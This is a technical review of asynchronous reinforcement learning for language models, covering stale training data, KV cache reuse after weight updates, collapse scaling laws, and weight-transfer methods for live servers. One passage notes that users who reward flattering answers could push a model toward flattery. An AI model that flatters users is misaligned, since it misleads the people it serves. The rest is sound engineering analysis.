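The same formula works for answers generated by several versions of the model. Fu and colleagues prove that for any such answer, there is a single policy that could have generated all of it. The text gets longer with every token, so no two positions in an answer have the same preceding text. One can therefore define a policy that behaves like version 7 at the positions version 7 generated and like version 8 at the rest. In practice, the server only has to record each token's probability when it chooses the token. The in-flight system described in *Li²SAO* (2026) gives every token its own version number for the same reason. The proof shows that the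 importance ratios are well defined for mixed answers, but not that older tokens are as useful as fresh ones.

A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained with the decoupled objective at a staleness limit of 4, scored 42.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. It scored 23.3 percent with ordinary PPO and 42.0 percent with synchronous training. At a limit of 8, it scored 41.0 percent with the decoupled objective and 35.7 percent with PPO. PPO should not do better with older data, so chance probably had a large effect on these scores. Fu and colleagues ran each experiment once, with the same random seed, and reported no error bars. The decoupled objective did better than PPO at both limits, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

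### How much faster AReaL was

The table gives the training hours for four models, the first two trained on mathematics and the others on programming. Verl is a widely used synchronous training system, and Fu and colleagues estimated its hours from its measured speed.

| Model size (weights) | AReaL, synchronous | Verl | AReaL, asynchronous | Score, synchronous and asynchronous AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
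| 1.5 billion | 41.0 h | 33.6 h | 14.8 h | 42.0%, 42.2% |
| 7 billion | 57.7 h | 52.1 h | 25.4 h | 63.0%, 63.1% |
| 14 billion | 48.8 h | 44.4 h | 21.9 h | 56.7%, 58.1% |
| 32 billion | 51.1 h | 46.4 h | 31.1 h | 61.2%, 61.0% |

The reported speedup of up to 2.77 times is the first row's 41.0 hours divided by 14.8. That speedup is relative to AReaL's own synchronous mode, which was slower than verl for every model. Compared with verl, AReaL was 2.27 times as fast for the smallest model and 1.5 times as fast for the largest.

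Only a small part of this speedup came from changing weights in the middle of answers. When Fu and colleagues tested interruption separately, it made generation 12 percent faster for the smallest model and 17 percent faster for the one with 7 billion weights. The rest must have come from other parts of the design, such as running generation and training at the same time.

Later papers report similar or larger gains. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) also pauses generation briefly and continues unfinished answers under the new weights. It completed 12,000 updates in 68.55 hours, compared with 164.77 hours for synchronous training. Accuracy after 6,000 updates was nearly the same, at 48.80 and 48.91 percent. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) reports that in-flight updates did not reduce accuracy and made training up to four times faster than when every generating program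 had to finish all its answers before each update.

### Keeping or recomputing the cache

The designers of these systems disagree about the KV cache, which AReaL rebuilds after every update and PipelineRL keeps.

Rebuilding the cache is faster than generating the text was, because a processor can work through existing tokens in parallel, but it still takes time. In PipelineRL's main experiment, the number of answers in progress was three times the number the trainer used in one update. If those answers were half finished on average, rebuilding the cache at each update would have required processing about 1.5 old tokens for every new one.

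Piché and colleagues tested what they lost by not doing this. They saved a checkpoint after each of 222 updates, then had the model write answers of up to 2,048 tokens and changed its weights every 64 tokens as it wrote, with a maximum lag of 32. They used the KL divergence to compare the resulting token probabilities with those of the newest checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average difference between two policies' log-probabilities for what the first one writes, and it is zero if the policies are identical.

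Piché and colleagues repeated this from three starting points, at updates 0, 100 and 190. Each time, answers with an old cache diverged only slightly more from the newest checkpoint than those with a rebuilt one, and both stayed close to it. Answers written entirely by an old version, as in conventional training, diverged more as the lag increased. They plot these results as curves but don't give numbers for the differences.

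*Olmo 3* also describes keeping the old cache, and Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) reports that recomputing it was unnecessary, possibly because the training formula already corrects for old data. That explanation is plausible because the server records the probabilities it actually used, so the importance ratio includes the old cache's effect on the probabilities of the next tokens.

The strongest evidence for rebuilding comes from coding agents, whose conversations are much longer than 2,048 tokens. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 4 billion weights. Some of its layers use ordinary attention, and others keep a running summary of the text so far, which also goes out of date when the weights change. They gave the model about 32,000 tokens of earlier work, with the cache and the summary ten updates old, and measured its predictions of the next 512 tokens.

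The average KL divergence was 0.00072 per token, 5.7 times what rounding errors alone produced. The old attention cache and the old summary each accounted for about half. The divergence is tiny for a single token, but over a thousand tokens the same rate would add up to about 0.7, so the model would typically be about twice as likely to write a given passage with the old cache as with a rebuilt one.

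Liu and colleagues therefore rebuild the whole cache after each update. Their training became much more stable, but they had also changed how they rounded numbers and distributed work among processors, so we can't attribute the improvement to the cache alone. The measurable difference they found in long conversations is compatible with the results of Piché and colleagues, who found little harm in short answers and used an ordinary attention model rather than one of Liu's design.

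A compromise, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is to keep the old cache until the model finishes its current turn, then recompute it for the earlier conversation before the next turn. Old and new weights still mix within a turn, but the mismatch doesn't last for the whole task. *KV4-RL* (2026) follows AReaL in rebuilding the cache of every unfinished answer after an update, while keeping the original token probabilities for the trainer.

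The question doesn't arise if the same version of the weights generates the whole answer. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at Huawei in which each generating program finishes its current group of answers before loading new weights. To avoid long waits within a group, the system predicts the length of each answer and groups answers of similar length. In one run, the data were about 3.3 training steps old when the trainer used them. Learning looked no worse than with synchronous training, although the comparison covered only 30 steps. *Laminar* (2025) similarly lets each generating program change versions when its own batch is finished or has moved elsewhere.

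### When the reader is a user

A live service has less reason to change weights in the middle of an answer. Cursor released a new version of Composer about every five hours. If an answer takes two minutes, an update has about a 0.7 percent chance of arriving while the model writes it. The service could let those answers finish under the old version and lose almost nothing, if it kept the old weights available for a few more minutes. For an agent that works for three hours, the chance is 60 percent, and letting it finish would keep the old version in use for much longer.

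If the service does switch versions, rebuilding the cache lets the new version process the earlier text correctly, but that version still has to continue text it might have written differently. Suppose version 7 of a coding agent has renamed a function in five of ten files when version 8 takes over. Version 8 might use a different name in the remaining files, or undo the change. In a training cluster, a muddled answer gets a low reward and the model may even learn from it, but in a live service somebody has to fix the files.

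Keeping the old cache adds to the risk. The closest evidence comes from *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026), which tested new releases of four models using the previous release's cache of a long text. One test asked for a single value from a list of about 32,000 tokens. With the old cache, GLM-5.3 gave wrong answers to only 4 percent of the questions it had answered correctly with its own cache, compared with 78 percent for an updated version of Qwen3.

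Answers to ordinary questions changed in ways that would be hard for a user to notice. On one set of questions, the new release of DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same first word-piece 87.5 percent of the time whether it used its own cache or the old one, but 46 percent of the answers diverged later. The average score hardly changed on that set, but fell from 61.7 to 54.7 on another. When asked where a man's father had died, the model answered Washington with its own cache and St. Louis with the old one, apparently because it had confused the father with the son.

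Besides facts, an old cache can preserve the way an earlier version of the model interpreted its instructions. A version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash without instruction training usually repeated the question instead of answering it, and scored zero. When it read the same prompt through the trained version's cache, it got up to 91 percent right, although its own weights hadn't changed. If an operator releases an update to stop a harmful behaviour, conversations that were already open might therefore not get the full benefit.

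Tao and colleagues studied complete releases, some of them months apart, so an update made after a few hours of training would probably do less damage. They also changed models before the answer began. Piché and colleagues and Fu and colleagues changed weights during an answer, but they compared whole training runs. They didn't check whether answers that crossed an update were wrong more often than other answers, or whether a reader could tell where the version changed.

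## How old the training data can be before learning collapses

Models trained with PipelineRL and AReaL learned well from data a few updates old, but those experiments weren't designed to find the point at which learning fails. Several studies from 2026 raised the lag until training collapsed, and some then tested ways to prevent it. In a typical collapse, the reward rises for a while, then falls abruptly and doesn't recover. All of these experiments took place in training clusters, without live users.

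### Lag and learning rate

The harm from old data depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Ten updates at a low learning rate can change a model less than one update at a high rate, so a lag of ten updates doesn't by itself show how much the model has changed since it produced the data.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the two together. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights on 7,500 mathematics problems, using GRPO with ordinary clipping and no other correction for old data. The generating processors received new weights every S updates, so the lag grew from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to 0.

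The table shows how many updates each run completed before it collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Song and colleagues derive two laws from these runs. If η is the learning rate, they are

$$\eta_{\max} \propto S^{-1}, \qquad t_{\text{collapse}} \propto \eta^{-1}$$

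Under the first law, doubling the interval between weight transfers halves the highest stable learning rate. Every run with Sη up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with Sη of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Further runs with the larger model were also stable at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. The second law gives the time to collapse for unstable runs. For both Llama models, the number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the value of S.

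The laws give predictions for S = 64, which Song and colleagues didn't test. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, Sη is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the run should collapse after about 320 updates. At half that rate, Sη is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still unstable, and the run should collapse after about 640 updates. At 4 × 10⁻⁸, the run should be stable.

An engineer who halved the rate and stopped the test after 500 updates would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. Rising rewards wouldn't rule out a later collapse either, because unstable runs can improve at first. If a service changed its weights every ten minutes, 640 updates would take more than four days.

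Song and colleagues suggest that old data add an error to each update, and that this error can point in the direction the weights have just moved, so the updates reinforce one another and the weights keep drifting the same way. Their optimizer adjusts the size of its steps so that, once the drift is steady, its speed depends mainly on the learning rate. The model collapses when the weights leave the region where the old data still give useful directions, which takes twice as long at half the speed. Below the stability boundary, the error is too weak compared with the noise to sustain the drift. This explanation fits the results, but Song and colleagues didn't measure the drift directly.

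The exponents are less certain than the table suggests. For the larger model, the highest stable rate was somewhere between 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ at S = 8, and between 0.8 and 1 × 10⁻⁷ at S = 32. Any exponent from about −0.5 to −1.3 would fit those ranges. The collapse times are also rounded, because Song and colleagues could judge a version only after it had been sent out to generate answers. With S = 32 and the highest learning rate, the first new version had already collapsed, so the failure could have happened at any of the first 32 updates. However, at each of four learning rates, three runs with different random seeds collapsed at the same point.

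The constants change from one setup to another. For Qwen3-8B, trained on a different set of problems, the product of updates and learning rate was 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the value for Llama. In an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, which shares an author with this one, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights collapsed sooner at larger lags, after about 220 updates at a lag of 8, 150 at a lag of 16 and 130 at a lag of 32. The theory allows for this if the drift hasn't yet reached its full speed, but the result means that the second law doesn't hold everywhere.

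### Old weights and different software

In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and sent new weights to the generating processors after every training step (a lag of 1) or every eight steps (a lag of 8). The test score stayed near 0.30 with a lag of 1. With a lag of 8, it peaked near 0.34 but had fallen to about 0.14 by step 449.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Song and colleagues' Llama models lasted only 32 updates and their Qwen3-8B only 64. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate, and their plain GRPO run at lag 8 also collapsed, but only after more than 400 steps. The constants from one experiment can therefore be wrong by a large factor for another model and training setup.

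Lag isn't the only reason why the recorded probabilities differ from the trainer's. Serving software and training software carry out the same calculation with different programs and rounding, so they can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Yang and colleagues divide the logarithm of the importance ratio into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\mu} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{then}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{then}}}{\mu}$$

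Here μ is the probability the serving software gave the token when it generated the answer, π_then is the probability the training software would have given it with the same weights, and π_now is the probability the training software gives it with the current weights. The first term on the right comes from the weight updates since the answer was generated, and the second from the difference between the serving and training software.

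Suppose the server gave a token a probability of 0.20. The trainer would have given it 0.22 with the same weights, and gives it 0.30 with its current weights. The total log ratio is log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, of which 0.31 comes from the weight updates and 0.10 from the difference in software. Reducing the lag to zero would remove only the 0.31.

### Why clipping doesn't guarantee an improvement

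Theory can say how much a mismatch might matter. Let J be a policy's expected reward, μ the old policy and π the new one. Yang and colleagues use the bound

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - 4\xi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{TV}}(\mu, \pi \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The real improvement is at least L minus a penalty for how far the policies differ, where L is the improvement estimated from the old data. ξ is the largest possible size of the reward. D_TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities for every possible next token. It is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they have no tokens in common. The penalty adds up these distances over the whole answer, averaged over answers from the old policy.

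For long answers, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. With rewards between −1 and 1, an average distance of only 0.001 per token gives a penalty of 4 for a 1,000-token answer, even though the expected reward can't change by more than 2. The bound is still useful because it shows that training should keep this distance small.

Clipping does not guarantee a small distance between the old and new policies, because it checks the importance ratio of only the token that the old policy chose. If the ratio of every possible token at a position stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the distance there could be no more than 0.1.

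Suppose the old policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new policy gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. If the old policy chose the first token, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 1, so clipping has no effect, even though the total variation distance between the policies is ½(0 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. A token's probability can also keep changing after its ratio is clipped, because updates from other tokens change the same weights.

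### Routing replay

Differences between serving and training software cause particular trouble in mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and Cursor's Composer 2. Many layers of such a model contain a set of small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the layer uses only those with the highest scores. If two experts have scores of 1.501 and 1.500 and only one can be used, a tiny rounding difference can make the trainer use a different expert from the server, which causes a large change in the calculation.

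Routing replay prevents this by having the server record which experts it used for each token. When the trainer processes the answer, it uses the same experts but calculates how much each one counts from the current router's scores, so the router can still learn. The experts' own weights may have changed since the answer was generated, so replay doesn't reproduce the server's whole calculation.

The rest of the arithmetic also has to match as closely as possible, as Cursor found with Composer 2. The servers used a compact four-bit number format for speed, so Cursor used it in training too when calculating token probabilities. In the standard version of the format, tokens processed together share a scaling factor, so one token's result depends on the others. This made training diverge, so Cursor gave each token its own factor. Training also diverged, after about a hundred steps, when Cursor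 used a faster, approximate division to convert numbers to this format. Cursor could use a more precise format to calculate the weight updates, because the servers never do that calculation.

Yang and colleagues got mixed results with routing replay. They scored each run by its best checkpoint on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one averaged ratio for a whole answer, replay raised the score from 32.25 to 34.00 percent at lag 1 and from 31.46 to 33.13 percent at lag 8. With ordinary GRPO at lag 8, replay lowered the score from 30.17 to 29.58 percent.

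GRPO and GSPO both collapsed at lag 8 without replay, and neither is reported to have collapsed with it. But the final mismatch at that lag was higher with replay (0.0218 versus 0.0110 for GRPO, and 0.0158 versus 0.0109 for GSPO). Replay removes one source of mismatch, but the updates can still add more than it removes. Replay is also not always necessary, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports that the same base model learned steadily for 300 iterations without it.

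### Limiting the lag, or leaving it alone

Limiting lag, as AReaL does, is the simplest safeguard, but a low limit can leave processors idle. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* tested several limits on Qwen3-8B and found that higher ones slowed early learning, most noticeably at 8.

*Laminar* sets no fixed limit on lag. Its generating programs finish their current answers before changing versions, so an answer's lag depends on how long it took to generate. When only a few long answers remain, Laminar moves them together onto fewer processors so that the others can switch to the new weights. The lag was typically below 3 and never above 4. Models with 7 and 32 billion weights learned 1.77 and 1.59 times as fast, respectively, as with synchronous training.

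Laminar measures these lags in training iterations, each of which contains 16 weight updates, so a lag of 4 can mean 64 updates. The lag stays low only because the answers finish soon enough, and nothing in the design would keep it low for an agent that works for several hours.

### Discarding old tokens or whole answers

A trainer can filter the data it receives instead of limiting how far generation may run ahead. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a filter for a Korean model with 250 billion weights, trained to carry out long tasks. As in AReaL, new weights can arrive in the middle of an answer, so the beginning may come from much older weights than the end. Discarding the whole answer would waste hours of an agent's work when its latest actions are still useful.

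Upstage therefore checks each token separately. Suppose the maximum lag is 5, and the trainer uses an answer only if at least half its tokens are within that limit. The trainer holds version 9 of the model, and the answer has 1,000 tokens. If version 3 generated the first 300 and later versions generated the rest, those 300 have a lag of 6, so the trainer ignores them and trains on the other 700. If version 3 had generated 600 tokens, the trainer would discard the whole answer.

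A separate filter drops any token whose importance ratio is too high or too low. This also blocks updates that would reverse a change that has gone too far, which PPO's clipping allows.

Answer length can also cause problems, because short answers finish first. A trainer that took answers in order of arrival would begin with mostly short ones and might learn a false connection between length and reward. To avoid this, Upstage generates several batches before training starts, sorts the answers by length and takes some from each part of the range. Within each length group, it uses the oldest answers first, before they become too old to use.

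PACE, the method proposed in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, shortens the wait between generation and training by controlling the backlog. If 120 answers are waiting and each update uses 12, a new answer will wait about ten updates. A longer queue doesn't make the trainer faster, so PACE discards part of the surplus. With 150 answers waiting and a target of 100, it calculates a rejection rate of one third, then smooths that rate over time.

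Rejecting the oldest answers would mainly remove long ones, which often come from harder problems. PACE therefore gives less weight to delay during generation when the policy has drifted little.

On six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 41.29 percent with PACE, 41.07 percent with synchronous training and 36.34 percent with unfiltered asynchronous training. Each update took 28 seconds with PACE and 97 seconds with synchronous training. Counting both kinds of delay equally gave an average of 39.20 percent, so the adjustment for long answers appears to have helped. The difference between PACE and unfiltered training was larger when a smaller model could also run code, with scores of 47.91 and 29.24 percent.

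### Changing the updates themselves

Yang and colleagues keep the old data but clip the most mismatched tokens more tightly. Their method finds the tenth of tokens in each batch with the largest log ratios, positive or negative. If q is the size of the log ratio at which this tenth begins, a token with a log ratio of size u has its clipping margin multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 + (u/q)^2}$$

Suppose q is 0.1 and a token has a ratio of 1.16, so u is about 0.15. The factor is then about 0.31, which lowers the usual upper limit of 1.2 to about 1.06. Ordinary clipping would still let training raise this token's probability, but the tighter limit doesn't. The lower limit stays at 0.8, so training can still lower the probability.

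Combined with GSPO and routing replay, this adaptive clipping scored 35.83 percent at lag 1 and 34.79 percent at lag 8, the best results in the study. Without it, GSPO with replay scored 34.00 and 33.13 percent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about half a problem. Avoiding a collapse at lag 8 matters more, but replay had already done that without adaptive clipping. Like ordinary clipping, adaptive clipping checks only the tokens that were chosen, so it can't enforce the theoretical bound.

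Xu and colleagues intervene later, after the trainer has calculated the gradient. They compare each gradient with the previous one by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine stayed near 0 in synchronous training, but with old data it rose before the collapse. At a lag of 8, it jumped around update 180, about 40 updates before the reward fell.

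Their method, gradient alignment control (GAC), leaves the gradient unchanged if the cosine is small. If the cosine is moderate, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that points in the previous direction. With a threshold of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.3, for example, it would reduce that part to a third and keep the rest. If the cosine is very large, GAC skips the update.

GAC provides some of the strongest evidence that a model can learn from very old data. With GAC at a lag of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7 percent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 53.8 percent for synchronous training and 48.0 percent for plain GRPO. Training with GAC also remained stable at a lag of 32, where plain GRPO collapsed.

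Song and colleagues' later results suggest that the cosine may be an unreliable warning. In a run close to the stability boundary, it fell to about 0.05, much as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse. It could also rise early in healthy runs, when the model was improving quickly. GAC might therefore miss a slow drift or hold back useful progress, although Xu and colleagues found that models trained with GAC learned about as fast as those trained synchronously.

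M2PO, another method for very old data, ignores tokens with extreme importance ratios until the remaining ratios in the batch are even enough. It did less well when other researchers tested it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments at a lag of 16, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.0 to 49.8 percent, but training was still unstable. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, it scored 38.82 percent, between the scores for unfiltered asynchronous training and synchronous training. Both groups of researchers were proposing competing methods and may have spent less time tuning M2PO than their own.

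### When feedback takes hours

In a live service, most of the lag may come from waiting for people. If a user takes two hours to react and the service changes its weights every ten minutes, the lag is

$$\frac{120 \text{ minutes}}{10 \text{ minutes}} = 12$$

before the record has spent any time in the trainer's queue. A reaction the next morning, 15 hours later, would have a lag of 90. More frequent updates would make the lag larger still.

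Several of the remedies work less well when the training data comes from users. If the model wrote its answer in a few seconds, every token is equally old, so Upstage's filter would keep or discard the whole answer. PACE can shorten the queue for the trainer, but not the time before the user reacts. It also discards surplus data. A cluster can easily replace that data by generating another answer, but a service can't ask a customer to repeat an afternoon's work.

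A fixed limit would also favour some users over others. With updates every ten minutes and a maximum lag of 8 updates, the trainer would lose all feedback that took longer than 80 minutes to arrive. Difficult tasks often take longest to check, so the model would learn mainly from easy ones. Slow feedback may also be the most accurate, because the user has had time to find mistakes.

Song and colleagues' first law suggests that updating more often may bring little benefit when feedback is slow. Their theory uses the average lag, and their larger Llama model was stable when average lag times learning rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁶. If the same limit applied to a constant delay of two hours, the choices would be:

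| Time between updates | Lag | Highest safe learning rate | Updates per day | Learning rate × updates per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 144 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 hour | 2 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 24 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last column roughly measures how far the weights can move in a day. It is the same for both schedules because the ten-minute schedule makes six times as many updates, but each must be a sixth as large. To learn faster without becoming unstable, the service would have to get feedback sooner or use one of the corrections for old data. This calculation extends the law beyond the conditions of the experiments, so it gives a reason to test both schedules but isn't enough to choose between them.

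Cursor avoided stale data by having Composer's trainer wait for data from the current version of the model, which limits how often the model can be updated.

The numerical thresholds may not apply to live services, because they come mainly from math problems whose answers a program can check. Users' reactions are much noisier. In Song and colleagues' theory, random noise raises the stability boundary because it breaks up the drift. But errors in people's feedback aren't always random. If users consistently reward answers that flatter them, for example, even fresh data will push the model in the wrong direction.

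A collapse may also be harder to recognize in a live service. In the experiments, the model suddenly could not solve problems it had solved before, and the reward fell at once. If users take hours to react, they could receive a dozen more versions before their first complaints reach the trainer.

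## Getting new weights into running servers: Composer 2 and its alternatives

Before servers can run a new version of a model, they have to load its weights into memory, which for a large model means moving a lot of data. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, so a full copy at two bytes per weight is about 2.1 terabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 28 minutes. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives the size of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion weights, which would be 5.6 terabytes at the same precision.

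Most of the weight transfer can happen while the old version keeps answering. Users notice only the last step, when a server switches to the new weights.

### Sending only the differences

Cursor avoided sending full copies of the weights, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). After every training step, each training machine compares its share of the weights with the copy it last uploaded, compresses the difference and puts it in cloud storage. The differences for the whole model come to "a handful of gigabytes". Five gigabytes would take four seconds to send over the connection above.

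Server clusters in the US and Europe download the differences and rebuild the weights independently, without a direct link to the training cluster. If the European cluster holds version 104 and the latest is 106, it fetches the differences for 105 and 106 and applies them in order. Compression and uploading run in the background, so the trainer doesn't wait.

These servers ran the model on simulated programming tasks, not customer requests. In its live loop, Cursor released a checkpoint only about every five hours, so even a half-hour transfer would have been tolerable there. But Fireworks, which ran the servers for Composer 2's training, says its loading system also works for live traffic, where it updates the copies of a model in turn.

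In the sample setup in Fireworks' *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a full copy of the weights was 1,024 GiB (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte) and the average difference was 20.3 GiB, or 2 percent of that. Over 50 steps, the total transfer fell by about 94 percent rather than 98, because the system also sends occasional full copies. Two full copies and 48 differences would give a 94 percent reduction. New weights reached clusters around the world within a few minutes, and replacing the old ones in the processors' memory took well under a minute.

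If one difference is missing or damaged, a server can't apply any of the later ones. Fireworks therefore checks each difference with a checksum and recommends sending a full copy of the weights every 20 or 30 steps, so that a server can recover from a missing or damaged difference.

### Why the differences are so small

Reinforcement learning changes almost every weight at each step, but by so little that most changes disappear in rounding. The trainer keeps a precise copy of the weights at four bytes each and rounds it to two bytes for the servers. In the usual two-byte format, BF16, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, an update typically moves a weight by about 0.000001, so only about one weight in 120 rounds to a new value. The other changes add up in the precise copy until they are large enough to change the rounded value.

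In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many weights each update changed in a model with 30 billion weights, using five kinds of reinforcement learning. Each update changed more than 99 percent of the precise weights, but only 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the rounded ones and 0.07 percent of those in a one-byte format.

The changes are scattered across the model. About 95 percent of its weight matrices contained at least one, so the trainer can't skip whole blocks as a recommender skips unchanged rows. It has to send the position of each changed weight along with the new value. If a fraction ρ of the weights changes, and each value takes two bytes and each position four, the data shrinks by a factor of

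$$\frac{2}{\rho\,(2+4)} = \frac{1}{3\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.0062, the factor is 54. Storing the distance from the previous changed weight instead of the full position saves two bytes per changed weight, and lossless compression shrinks the values to about 60 percent of their size. Each changed weight then takes 3.2 bytes, and the factor rises to about 100. Across four models with 8 to 671 billion weights, the data was 32 to 54 times smaller before these two steps and 60 to 101 times smaller after them.

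The rebuilt weights matched the trainer's exactly. Hu and colleagues cut the transfer time for a model with 106 billion weights from 45.6 to 2.3 seconds on a slow network, even without the extra compression.

A 100-fold reduction would bring Composer 2's 2.1 terabytes down to 21 gigabytes. Cursor's "handful" is smaller, perhaps because its servers used a four-bit format, where rounding hides more of the changes. A service that trains for many steps between releases would save less, because different weights cross a rounding boundary at each step and the difference has to include all of them.

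### Installing the weights

Operators can install new weights in four main ways:

| Method | Pause | Extra memory | Can users meet two versions at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause every server and overwrite the weights | About 1 to 50 seconds for the whole service | Transfer buffers, often a few gigabytes per processor | No, but one answer may come from both versions |
| Load a second copy, then switch | Almost none | A full copy of the model | Yes, if the old copy finishes its conversations |
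| Drain and replace servers in turn | None, if the other servers can take the traffic | None per server, but the service needs spare capacity | Yes, until the last server changes |
| Swap a LoRA adapter | Almost none | Tens of megabytes per version | Yes, if the old adapter stays loaded |

*When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed weight updates that pause every server, using a training cluster with 16 processors for training and 16 for generating answers. In the standard method, the trainer assembles the full weights and broadcasts them to every server processor, which keeps only the part it needs. For a model with 30 billion weights, each update took 6.9 to 7.2 seconds, including the time to stop and restart generation. The paper's own system sends each processor only the part it needs and converts it to the server's format on the way, which took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds.

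The whole training run produced only 5 to 7 percent more text per second, because the pauses had taken up little of the total time. In a separate test, the new system needed 0.91 GiB of extra memory per processor, compared with 2.3 to 5.3 GiB for the alternatives at their fastest settings.

Larger models take longer to update. Moonshot's *Checkpoint Engine*, a program for distributing weights, updates the trillion-weight Kimi K2 across thousands of processors in about 20 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that SGLang, another widely used serving program, paused for 53 seconds with broadcasting and 7.2 seconds with direct transfers. Loading the same model from disk took several minutes. The direct method needs 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory for each training processor. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde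 and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct transfer of a copy with two bytes per weight took 7.5 seconds in vLLM. The tests used different hardware and number formats, so they don't show which program is fastest.

If each update pauses the server for 7.2 seconds, the daily total is 36 seconds with five updates a day and 17 minutes with an update every ten minutes.

vLLM's documentation page *Async Reinforcement Learning* lists three settings for handling requests during a weight update, and each affects users differently. "Abort" cuts off every unfinished answer. "Wait" lets unfinished answers finish but rejects new requests until the update is over. If the longest answer needs three more minutes, the server rejects new requests for at least that long. "Keep" freezes unfinished answers and queues new requests, so people see a delay instead of an error. Fireworks does the same by default.

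Stopping many processors together is also difficult. When a model is spread over several groups of processors, each group may need the others to complete a calculation. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes how one group could stop for an update while another waited for it to join a calculation, so that both waited forever. In the new version, a group that receives the order to pause keeps taking part in the others' calculations. The groups regularly check whether all of them have received the order, and stop together once they have.

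A server can switch to new weights with almost no pause if it loads them into spare memory and then redirects requests to them, but it needs enough memory for two copies of the model. A server with 16 processors of 141 gigabytes each has about 2,260 gigabytes. A one-terabyte model leaves 1,260 gigabytes for KV caches, and a second copy would reduce that to 260, enough for about a fifth as many conversations. Operators can keep the second copy in cheaper ordinary memory, but then the server has to pause while it copies the weights to the processors.

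LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a standby program that can take over in less than a second. It shares the main program's weights in memory, so it doesn't need a second copy. This protects users from a software crash but doesn't help with an update, since the new version has different weights.

**Swapping an adapter.** If training changes only a LoRA adapter, the server can keep the main model in place and replace just the adapter. Fireworks says adapters are tens of megabytes and the swap is nearly instant. One server can hold several adapters and use the one named in each request, so an old conversation can keep its old adapter while new ones get the latest. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes software that also sends each request to a server that already holds the right adapter.

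vLLM can also replace an adapter under its existing name, as a copy of its documentation on Mintlify explains. This is convenient, but the server may then reuse old caches by mistake, the problem that Cao and colleagues identified. Giving each version its own name avoids this. vLLM also warns that loading adapters into a running server is a security risk, and advises against it in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. Someone who could load an adapter could change how the model behaves for everyone using it.

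Composer's live loop changed all the model's weights, so Cursor would have had to train it differently to use adapters.

### Ten servers updated in turn

In a rolling replacement, the operator stops sending new requests to one server, waits for the answers in progress to finish (draining), installs the new weights, tests them and returns the server to service. The operator then repeats these steps on the next server.

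Suppose a service has ten servers, each 80 percent busy. Taking one out leaves the other nine 89 percent busy, but taking out two would leave the remaining eight fully busy, so the operator updates one at a time. Each server needs two minutes to drain, one to install the weights and one to test, so the whole update takes 40 minutes. During that time, no user gets an error or waits for the new weights to load.

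During those 40 minutes, the service runs both versions. When the fifth server is out, four servers have the new version and five the old one. If the load balancer, which distributes requests, picks a server at random for each message, the chance that two consecutive messages in a conversation reach different versions is

$$2 \times \frac{4}{9} \times \frac{5}{9} \approx 49\%$$

The average over the whole update is about 30 percent. A coding agent could plan a change with the new version, write it with the old one, and check it with the new one.

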